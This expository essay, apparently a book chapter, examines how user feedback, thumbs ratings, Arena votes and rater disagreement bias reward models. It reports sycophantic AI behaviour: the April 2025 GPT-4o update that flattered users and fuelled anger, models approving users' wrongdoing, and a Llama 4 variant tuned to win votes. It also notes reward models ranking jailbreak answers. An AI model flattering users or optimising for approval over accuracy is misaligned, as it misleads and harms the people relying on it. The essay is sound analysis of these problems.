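Paid raters judge the answers a developer assigns them, often to questions somebody else wrote. Users of a live chatbot judge answers to their own questions, without pay or instructions, and only when they choose to. Some click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Others choose between two answers side by side, as on Chatbot Arena.

A side-by-side vote is an ordinary preference label, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer. It does not show what the user would have preferred, and a thumbs-down can mean that the answer was false, rude or just unwelcome.

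### Who responds and what they can check

Few users give any feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, about 4 per cent of which contained feedback. That figure includes written remarks, some as brief as "wrong", but not clicks on thumbs buttons. The paper also cites work that found thumbs ratings and short replies sparse and noisy.

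A low response rate does little harm if the people who respond are typical, but annoyed users may click more readily than contented ones. Let s be the share of users who are satisfied with an answer, a the share of satisfied users who click thumbs-up, and b the share of dissatisfied users who click thumbs-down. Then

share of clicks that are thumbs-up = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Suppose an answer that agrees with the user satisfies 80 per cent of users, and that 2 per cent of satisfied users click thumbs-up while 8 per cent of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Half the clicks are then thumbs-up. Now suppose an answer that corrects the user also satisfies 80 per cent, but 16 per cent of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down because they dislike being corrected. Only a third of the clicks are then thumbs-up. A reward model trained on these clicks would score the correction lower,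 although it satisfied just as many people. Collecting more clicks would not help, because the users who click would still not represent all users.

*Feedback by Design* interviewed 16 people to find out why feedback is so rare and vague. Eleven of them had used chatbots for complex work such as coding or research. The paper identified four barriers. When a chatbot loses track of the goal, users tend to give up instead of correcting it. Users also find that verifying answers takes a lot of effort, struggle to put into words what is wrong, and give too little detail for the chatbot to act on.

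The difficulty of verifying answers matters most for quick ratings. One participant looked only at the high-level structure of an answer and called this "more of a gut check". Another, when short of time, copied and pasted answers without thinking about feedback. Several of the less experienced participants did not know they could give feedback at all. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, but they are a reason not to assume that a user who approves an answer has checked it.

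The researchers then built a chatbot interface with extra tools, such as comments attached to a passage and a panel of clarifying questions from the model. Twenty people did one writing task with it and another with ordinary ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. They gave more feedback with the tools, and the feedback was better in that it referred to the goal, specified what to change and was clear. The trial did not test whether they caught more factual errors.

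The software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes Chatbot Arena's voters as "a large community of model enthusiasts" in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. They choose to spend time comparing chatbots, so their tastes may differ from those of people who use ChatGPT for practical tasks.

### What users know that paid raters do not

Users still have some advantages over hired raters. Someone who asks for a letter to a landlord knows what happened, what they want from the landlord and how angry they wish to sound, while a paid rater has to guess all this from the prompt. The writing tasks in the interface trial drew on participants' own experience so that only the participants could supply the information the chatbot lacked. Users can also test an answer by running the code or cooking the recipe, although many will rate the answer or close the window before they know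 the result.

Users' prompts also reflect what people currently do with chatbots, while a fixed set of prompts written by a developer goes out of date. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, acknowledges that a site where people can ask new questions every day can, in principle, keep up with the models and reveal uses that their makers did not foresee.

This advantage is greatest when the user's wishes define a good answer, as with the letter, and smallest when people ask a question because they do not know the answer. A user who asks whether muscle turns into fat knows what they want to find out, but will have trouble judging whether the chatbot's answer is correct.

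### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

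In a brief explanation published on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Three days later, OpenAI published a fuller account of the training and testing, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), who had called the first explanation "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

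According to the fuller account, OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

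A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If a developer gives the thumbs signal a weight of w and the primary signal the rest, then

combined reward gap = (1 − w) × primary gap + w × thumbs gap

Suppose the primary signal scores agreeing answers 0.5 lower than corrections, the thumbs signal scores them 0.8 higher, and the two are averaged with weight w on the thumbs signal. When w is 0.2, the combined gap is −0.24, so the reward still favours correction. When w is 0.5, the gap is +0.15, so the reward favours agreement. The change happens at a w of about 0.38. These numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI did not give its weights in either account, but they show how adding a new signal can reverse the effect of training even if the old one stays the same.

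Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

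The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI says that such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the test judged the model partly by the thumbs-up clicks it had learned to earn. The testers' unease was more independent evidence because it did not come from the same source as the new reward.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results were good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the incident, before any improvement had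 been measured.

People outside OpenAI could confirm the behaviour but not its cause. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, one person complained that the model called users brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. This is an anecdote, but OpenAI's own description and its withdrawal of the update support it.

OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, makes this explanation sound simpler and more certain by reporting that the company attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on thumbs reactions. OpenAI does not report training the same update with and without the thumbs data, which it would have to do to isolate the data's effect. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that tests of user approval can miss sycophancy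 than that thumbs data caused it.

### Advice that takes the user's side

OpenAI also said that it had underestimated how many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how chatbots answer such requests and how the answers affect people. They focused more on approval of the user's actions and self-image, which they call social sycophancy, than on agreement with factual claims.

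The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, a total of 11,587 prompts. An AI judge classified the answers. The researchers then calculated the share that approved of what the user had done or planned to do, counting only answers that took a clear position on it.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, people's answers approved 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. This seems to mean percentage points, since the researchers label each model with its difference from the human rate, and would put the models at about 87 per cent. Another 2,000 prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers used only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases. On 6,560 statements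 about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47 per cent of the time.

The calculation excluded the many answers that took no clear position. For the harmful acts, the median number of answers included was 1,432, or 22 per cent of the total, so explicit approval made up about a tenth of all answers. The excluded answers may still do harm, since the researchers found that people often read a neutral answer as approval.

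Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels and read an AI answer that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up either to take their side or not to. The researchers checked that the affirming version approved about as often as leading commercial models do.

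The table gives the estimated effect of an affirming answer compared with a critical one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
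| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received affirming answers were less inclined to apologise or change their behaviour, but they thought the answers were better and trusted the chatbot more. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who received critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received affirming answers. This may be partly because the affirming answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

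In the experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone. Half the affirming answers and half the critical ones were warm and informal, while the others were neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The approval itself changed people's judgement, so only making a chatbot sound less friendly would probably not fix the main problem.

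Telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement either, although they rated the same text lower than when they believed a person had written it.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot separate the effect of approval from that of criticism. Some of the difference may be because critical answers made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. The researchers measured intentions straight after the exchange and did not check whether anyone later reconciled.

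Participants also never chose between an affirming and a critical answer. Each person saw only one kind, as with a thumbs button, so the preference for affirmation comes from comparing the ratings of separate groups. We estimate from the confidence interval for the live chat that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random person from the affirming group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 59 per cent of the time. That is close to the 60–40 split in the example of muscle and fat, where strong optimisation turned a modest preference into near-universal agreement.

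The last row of the table also bears on OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. If people intend to return to a chatbot that takes their side, counting repeat visits will reward affirmation just as counting thumbs does. Detecting the harm would require finding out how the quarrel turned out.

### Rating answers to one's own prompts

If Shapira and colleagues are right that raters are more likely to share a mistake in a prompt when they wrote the prompt themselves, ratings from users should make reward models more sycophantic.

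Whether a reward model favours agreeing with a user's mistake or correcting it can depend on who rates the answers. Suppose that raters who share the mistake choose the agreeing answer 80 per cent of the time, and that other raters choose it 20 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of paid raters share the mistake, the agreeing answer wins 26 per cent of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it 1.05 below the correction. If users rate the answers instead and 70 per cent of them share the mistake, the agreeing answer wins 62 per cent of comparisons and scores 0.49 above the correction.

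A personal stake could push ratings in the same direction, since a user may enjoy hearing that they were right about a quarrel that means nothing to a paid rater. But users also suffer the consequences of bad advice, which gives them a reason to welcome a correction. Some of the people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* complained that chatbots agreed with them when they were wrong, and one said it was uncomfortable to be told what they wanted to hear. Raters can also favour such answers without a personal stake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they sometimes chose a persuasive defence of someone else's misconception.

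The results of Cheng and colleagues do not settle whether a personal stake makes people favor affirming answers more. Affirmation raised quality ratings least among people who discussed their own conflicts, by 0.46 points, compared with 0.64 and 0.90 in two experiments with imagined conflicts. But the comparison is imperfect, because the live chats ran for eight turns and took different directions, while each person with an imagined conflict read a single prepared answer. The people in those two experiments were also asked to take the user's place, so they were not detached judges.

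A direct test would show the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote the prompt and to strangers, then compare how often each group chose the answer that agreed with the writer. Arena once collected votes in roughly this way for videos. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, several people could vote on the same pair of generated videos from August 2025, and the site published one ranking from all the votes and another from only the prompt writers' votes. It dropped the second ranking in March 2026, when only prompt writers could still vote. Comparing the two rankings could show whether prompt writers and other voters have different tastes, but it would reveal little about sycophancy, since a video seldom agrees or disagrees with a false belief.

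### How Arena adjusts votes for style

People voting on text answers reward length and formatting as well as other qualities. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, then Arena), introduced a correction for this. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

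P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m_A − m_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here m is the strength of each chatbot, z is the difference between the two answers on a feature, and γ is the weight of that feature. The method estimates all the strengths and weights together from the votes. It then ranks chatbots by m alone, which amounts to ranking them by how often each would win if both answers had the same length and layout.

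The differences are relative. For length, z starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). LMSYS then put the features on a common scale so that their weights could be compared. Length had a weight of 0.249, lists 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019. Between equally strong chatbots, one unit more of length therefore raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 56 per cent, while one unit more of lists raises it by less than a point.

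Leaving length out of the formula increased the weight of lists to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists was due to length.

The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. A version of ChatGPT stayed first. Before the adjustment, small, cheap models that wrote long, well-formatted answers had ranked level with much larger ones.

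Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone, using an AI model to label each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Under the extended method, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. These results are compatible with the finding that tone did not change people's judgements of a quarrel. Arena measured which answer people liked, and its data cannot separate the effect of an enthusiastic tone from that of other features the enthusiastic answers shared.

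The same problem affects the original adjustment, as LMSYS acknowledged. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be better. If voters favour it for the explanation, the formula can still attribute the win to length and rank a thorough chatbot too low. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

The adjustment also corrects only for features that somebody has thought to include. If two answers have the same length and layout, every z is zero and the vote counts in full, even if the winning answer contains made-up evidence or flatters the voter. The method corrects the ranking but doesn't change the individual votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on those votes has to deal with the bias separately.

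A public ranking also gives developers a reason to aim for votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it had released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the released version to the ranking and tightened its rules. The experimental version was the same one that lost ground once Arena adjusted for tone and emojis.

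Arena has continued to find biases as its methods change. In March 2026, it began interrupting a tenth of ordinary conversations on the site with a choice between two models, which brings in votes from people who had not set out to compare anything. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. In August 2025, it had left its ranking of search chatbots without a style adjustment because style affected those votes differently.

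In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The ranking uses both users' votes and their actions, such as downloading the resulting file, expressing disapproval or asking the agent to try again. A download suggests that the work was of some use, which a vote alone does not. But such measures can also mislead. One originally recorded only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user had pointed it out, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to do well. Arena changed the formula in September to give credit for getting things right the first time.

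## Answers that spare the user effort

A user who clicks thumbs-up may be rewarding an answer for being easy to use as well as for being right. Ease is useful because it saves the user from searching a long answer for one figure. But some effort, such as following a calculation, gives the user a chance to spot a mistake.

### Wasted and useful effort

Suppose someone asks how much paint to buy for two coats on the walls of a room 4 metres by 5 metres and 2.5 metres high. A chatbot repeats the question, recommends careful preparation, gives the answer of 4.5 litres under a third heading, and asks whether the user would like help with colours. Shortening the response to "4.5 litres" would save the user reading time, but it wouldn't show that the figure covers only one coat.

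A better answer is "9 litres for two coats. The walls measure 18 × 2.5 = 45 square metres, and a litre usually covers about 10." It takes a few seconds longer to read than the number alone, but the user can check the arithmetic and compare the coverage with the label on the tin. If the label says 8 square metres per litre, they need about 11 litres.

A clarifying question is worth the user's effort when the reply could change the answer. If a user asks how much paint to buy, whether they plan to paint the ceiling could change the answer by 4 litres, but a question about colours would only delay them.

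Designers use the word "friction" for anything that slows a user down. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) distinguish friction that only uses up attention, such as clutter and slow loading, from friction that makes people compare and analyse.

### The checking loop

Easy answers could create a feedback loop in training. Users check an easy answer less, so they miss its errors and rate it well. Training on those ratings then produces more answers like it.

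Users do not visibly check most answers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 user replies to chatbot answers. When an answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7 per cent of replies asked for support or disputed it. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), rates of hovering over and clicking on references stayed below 25 per cent on every platform. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

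Studies differ on how many people say they always verify a chatbot's answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 per cent of participants said they did. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), only 14 of about 1,000 respondents said so, and nearly all the others said they verified some answers. A participant in the 2025 study checked answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me". Someone with that habit would be less likely to check a clear and polished answer.

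It is harder to show that ease itself reduces checking. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) compared 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced finished work, such as a document, an app or code, to 8,621 in which it did not. Users in the first group were more likely to state their goal and specify a format, but less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), ask for Claude's reasoning (3.1 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points).

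Polish may explain this, but Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less in such tasks, or that users test the work elsewhere, such as by running the code. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Biswas and Lin found little sign that authoritative wording stops users from questioning an answer. Answers that invoked research, reports or experts drew slightly more questions and objections than other answers, and the features of an answer predicted the user's reaction only a little better than chance. The data include only what users typed, so someone who looked up a claim and said nothing counts as having accepted it. Users also rarely had a link to open. A word search found appeals to authority in 31.9 per cent of answers (perhaps 21 per cent after allowing for false matches), but only 1.33 per cent contained a web address.

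A simple calculation shows why ease can work in either direction. If p is the chance that an answer is wrong, L the time the user would lose by acting on the error, and c the time it takes to check, then a check that always finds the error saves on average

p × L − c

Suppose an error would waste an hour and 5 per cent of answers are wrong. Checking an answer then saves up to three minutes on average, so a five-minute search is not worthwhile, but spending one minute following a link to the right passage is. An answer that makes checking easier should therefore lead to more of it. But if polish convinces the user that only 1 per cent of answers are wrong, they will expect a check to save just 36 seconds and will not follow even the link. A respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of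 AI."

Some direct evidence suggests that people miss errors in plausible answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw no explanation or sources agreed with 78.2 per cent of wrong answers and 67.2 per cent of right ones. They also spent less time on wrong answers (0.89 minutes) than on right ones (1.05 minutes). The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so they do not expect wrong answers to be more convincing in general.

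Experiments have also measured the later steps separately. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, for example, training on uninformed ratings made false assurances more common. It is still an inference that raters skip checks because an answer is easy, and that enough of the resulting ratings exist to change a commercial chatbot. To test the whole loop, researchers would need to present the same answers in easier and harder forms, record who checked them, and train a chatbot on each set of ratings.

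### Advice in eight styles

If easy answers discourage checking, requiring more effort might encourage it. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true. Participants gave a first verdict, then could ask for advice and change their minds. They asked for advice 77 per cent of the time.

The researchers wrote the advice by hand in eight styles, with five claims for each style. The baseline, called Oracle, stated the key evidence. Three other styles were designed to mislead people by leaving out the crucial fact, adding absurd details or raising a false doubt. The table compares the baseline with the remaining four.

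| Style of advice | Gain in accuracy after advice | Extra time compared with Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement (Oracle) | Significant | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Scaffold Explanation) | 21.6 points, significant | 11.7 seconds, significant |
| Related but distracting facts (Alternative Framing) | 10.3 points, not significant | 7.3 seconds, not significant |
| Competing interpretations (Interpretive Alternative) | Not significant | 19.4 seconds, not significant |
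| Questions (Socratic Questioning) | Not significant | 18.3 seconds, significant |

Average accuracy over all eight styles rose from 56.1 to 72.3 per cent. Socratic Questioning clearly took extra time, but there was no sign that it helped (p = 0.57). For the claim that Phil Knight created ASICS, the question was how Nike and ASICS were connected. That is a good hint for someone who knows that Knight co-founded Nike, but others could only guess. Step-by-step reasoning also took longer than a direct statement, but it gave people facts to reason with.

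Participants found Interpretive Alternative the hardest style to understand and use. It follows a fact with several doubts about what the fact means. One participant called it "very frustrating" and eventually read only the opening statement. Participants were generally more frustrated with styles that confused them more and took longer.

People liked the Alternative Framing style best and described it as quick and uncomplicated, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. Their confidence rose after advice in every style, including those that did not make them more accurate. Training on their preferences would therefore not have favoured the most useful advice.

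The ranking of styles is uncertain. Each claim appeared in only one style, so an easy set of five claims could make a style look effective. The paper reports the largest gain for Scaffold Explanation in one place and for Oracle in another. Also, 26 of the 40 claims were false, so calling every claim false would have scored 65 per cent, more than participants scored before receiving advice. A style could therefore raise accuracy just by making people suspicious, which may be why advice with absurd details produced a gain of 17.7 points.

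### Pauses, questions and restrictions

*Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) studies friction that a chatbot adds to a conversation, such as asking clarifying questions, stating assumptions, restating details and pausing with a remark like "Let me think". Recorded conversations with pauses tended to be longer, though the evidence for this was weak.

The researchers then had chatbots complete tasks for a user simulated by another language model. In a booking task, the chatbots succeeded 56.4 per cent of the time without added friction, 59.9 per cent when they asked clarifying questions and 61.9 per cent when they restated the booking details. Repetition wastes effort in the paint example, but here it let the user confirm that the chatbot had understood. Combining questions, stated assumptions and restated details raised success to 62.8 per cent.

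In a simulated household, a chatbot that could ask questions succeeded in 59.0 per cent of tasks, while one that could not talk to the user at all succeeded in 51.5 per cent. Success fell to 46.1 per cent when the same three kinds of friction were combined. İnan and colleagues suspect that the chatbot used so many of its permitted steps to talk that it had too few left for the task. They did not test whether pauses improved success, and a simulated user cannot get annoyed as a person would.

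They also point out that developers rarely collect preference labels for conversations with several turns. A rater who compares single replies sees the delay caused by a clarifying question, but not the better booking that follows. Such labels could teach a chatbot to guess in cases where it should ask the user.

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) reports a test in which 24 people each wrote short passages alone, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six versions that added friction to every exchange. One version replied only with questions, and another with a single sentence. A third required prompts of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many words as the user had written. A fourth made users draft their own answer first. The fifth showed its reply only while the user held down four keys, and the sixth hid its reply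 every 15 seconds until the user reopened it.

Compared with the ordinary chatbot, all six altered versions increased participants' workload, writing time and sense that the writing was their own. Participants took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, and every altered version took them longer on average than writing alone. When they later tried to reproduce their passages, they scored 0.38 out of 1 for those written with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 for those written with the version that asked questions and 0.88 for those written alone. Five of the six altered versions improved this score, but only the question and single-sentence versions also made participants better at recognising their exact wording.

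Questions helped people remember an essay but did not help them judge claims. A writer can answer questions about an opinion by developing their own ideas, but someone judging a claim needs facts they may not have. Even writers sometimes found the questions useless. One had already chosen an argument and wanted information to support it, but got more questions.

Participants spent some of the added effort working around the restrictions. One met the minimum length by filling prompts with repeated letters. Another said that when the text disappeared, they thought about how to cope with the loss instead of developing their ideas. Chen and Gero did not measure whether any of the versions helped people find errors, and the writing topics required no outside facts.

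### Whether ease weakens checking

Xu and colleagues argue that frictionless interfaces lead people to check answers less carefully. They say users mistake a single, fluent conclusion for an accurate one, stop thinking once they have it, and over time lose the knowledge they need to judge later answers. They propose that several AI systems present their disagreements, with one acting as devil's advocate, and leave the user to decide. They would make exceptions for low-stakes questions and some urgent decisions.

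The paper's own data come from classifying 1,223 research papers and show that most research on AI interfaces aims to reduce friction. The data don't measure how users behave, and the paper presents its claims about users as hypotheses for later experiments to test.

The existing experiments give this position mixed support. People remembered less of what they wrote with the ordinary chatbot, which fits the idea that ease reduces involvement. But direct statements were the fastest form of advice and still made people more accurate, while competing interpretations frustrated people and did not significantly improve their accuracy. The style that raised a false doubt, which Sabouri and colleagues liken to devil's advocacy, also made people significantly more accurate. However, most of the claims were false, so suspicion alone could have had this effect. The direct statements always contained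 correct evidence, so the experiment did not test fluent but wrong answers, the case that worries Xu and colleagues most.

Whether friction directs people to answers that need checking matters more than the amount of friction. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a chatbot displayed its uncertainty at different levels of detail. When it showed uncertainty for the answer as a whole, participants did less outside checking of correct answers than of wrong ones. Showing uncertainty for individual relations made participants less likely to click on links than in the baseline condition. So a warning meant to prompt care can reduce checking if users treat it as a substitute for checking.

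### The puzzle of length

Many studies, including Wu and Aji's comparison of answers of about 50 and 100 words, have found that raters tend to favour longer answers. They would favour shorter ones if they simply preferred whatever took least effort.

One explanation is that raters take length as a sign of thoroughness. At 240 words a minute, a 100-word answer takes about 25 seconds to read, only 12 or 13 seconds more than a 50-word one. Looking up its claims could take several minutes. If the longer answer reassures a rater enough to skip that search, the rater saves effort overall. A rater who only skims may notice the length without spending even the extra seconds.

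In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer explanations reassure people. They gave 179 participants answers with explanations of three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The researchers measured confidence, so the idea that this reassurance replaces checking is still an inference.

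Longer answers can also save effort without misleading anyone, because they leave users with less to ask. Chen and Gero's participants sent an average of 6.0 messages per task to the version that replied in single sentences, compared with 2.1 to the ordinary chatbot. A rater who favours the longer answer may just expect the shorter one to require more messages.

If raters use length as a substitute for checking answers, they should favor long answers less when they already know which answers are correct or have examined them closely. The relatively careful raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did usually prefer the shorter version. But the longer versions added only padding, so raters who like long answers because they save follow-up questions would also have had no reason to prefer them.

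## Differences between raters and the time they take

A reward model usually learns from many raters' labels as if one person supplied them. But raters disagree for different reasons. They may have different values, so one prefers blunt advice and another prefers gentle advice. They may differ in knowledge, as with the clock puzzle. Some take more care and check claims that others accept. The same rater can also judge differently at the start of a shift than after six hours of reading disturbing conversations.

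A developer would need to respond differently to each of these reasons, but a preference label doesn't record them. Checking cannot settle whether blunt advice is better, so the developer has to choose whose taste to follow or let the chatbot adapt to the user. For the clock question, which raters can check, the developer should trust those who know the answer or checked it. If fatigue changes a rater's judgement, a shorter shift may help.

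### What pooling does to a divided vote

Suppose that 70 per cent of raters judge on a first reading and pick a polished, wrong answer over a plain, correct one 70 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent check the claims and pick the polished answer 10 per cent of the time. Its share of all comparisons is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52

A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these votes scores the polished answer 0.08 above the correct one.

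Now fit a separate reward model to each group. The quick raters' votes give the polished answer a lead of 0.85, and the checkers' votes put it 2.20 behind. The average over all raters is

0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 2.20 = −0.07

so the correct answer comes out slightly ahead. The results differ because the score difference grows faster than the vote share as a vote becomes lopsided. Going from 50 to 70 per cent adds 0.85 to the difference, while going from 70 to 90 per cent adds 1.35. Pooling the votes first hides how lopsided the checkers' verdict was.

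Training can turn this small difference into a large one. Suppose a chatbot gives the polished answer 30 per cent of the time before training. Under the exponential formula for RLHF with β = 10, that share rises to 49 per cent with the pooled score but falls to 18 per cent with the averaged one.

Averaging the scores is not always fairer. The checkers' votes mostly go one way because checking makes them reliable, and they may not care more about the result than the other raters do. If the two groups disagreed about taste, averaging would let a consistent minority override a less consistent majority.

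### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this problem in general form. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, instructions or tiredness.

They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model with unlimited data then ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, provided that raters compare every pair equally often. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. The model can therefore score one answer above another that most raters prefer. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers 60 per cent of the time, so its average is also 60 per cent. B beats A only 40 per cent of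 the time but always beats C, so its average is 70 per cent, and the reward model scores it above A.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would come first. A paid rater has little to gain from this, but people who want a public chatbot to favour their cause might try it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that votes don't measure how much each voter gains or loses. In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its mostly well-off customers, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. To use our own numbers, suppose that mentioning the grant lowers an answer's usefulness by 1 point for 80 per cent of customers and raises it by 20 points for the other 20 per cent, who are poorer.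 Usefulness rises by 3.2 points on average, but 80 per cent of customers vote against the mention. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, average usefulness would fall by 0.4 points, but the votes would split the same way, however many the company collected.

Pooling does less harm when the hidden context affects all answers in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the reward model then ranks answers by their average value to raters. Random lapses of attention may meet this requirement, but a bias toward bold headings does not, because it helps only the answers that have them.

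### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each answer a range of scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ means that the answer's score depends heavily on hidden context, such as who is judging. It does not mean that the model has too little data, so it can stay large however many labels the developer collects. A categorical version spreads probability over a set of evenly spaced scores and can represent two opposed camps.

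The researchers tested both on Anthropic's public preference data. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's training data did not record which. When the μ-and-σ model learned from only one kind of comparison, the text of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77 per cent for harmlessness. When it learned from both kinds together, the figure fell to 53 per cent. This drop revealed the conflict between the two sets of labels.

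They then tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts. The cautious versions judge an answer by the 1st percentile of its range of scores.

| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred | Helpful answer picked |
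|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| μ and σ, judged by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| μ and σ, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, judged by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

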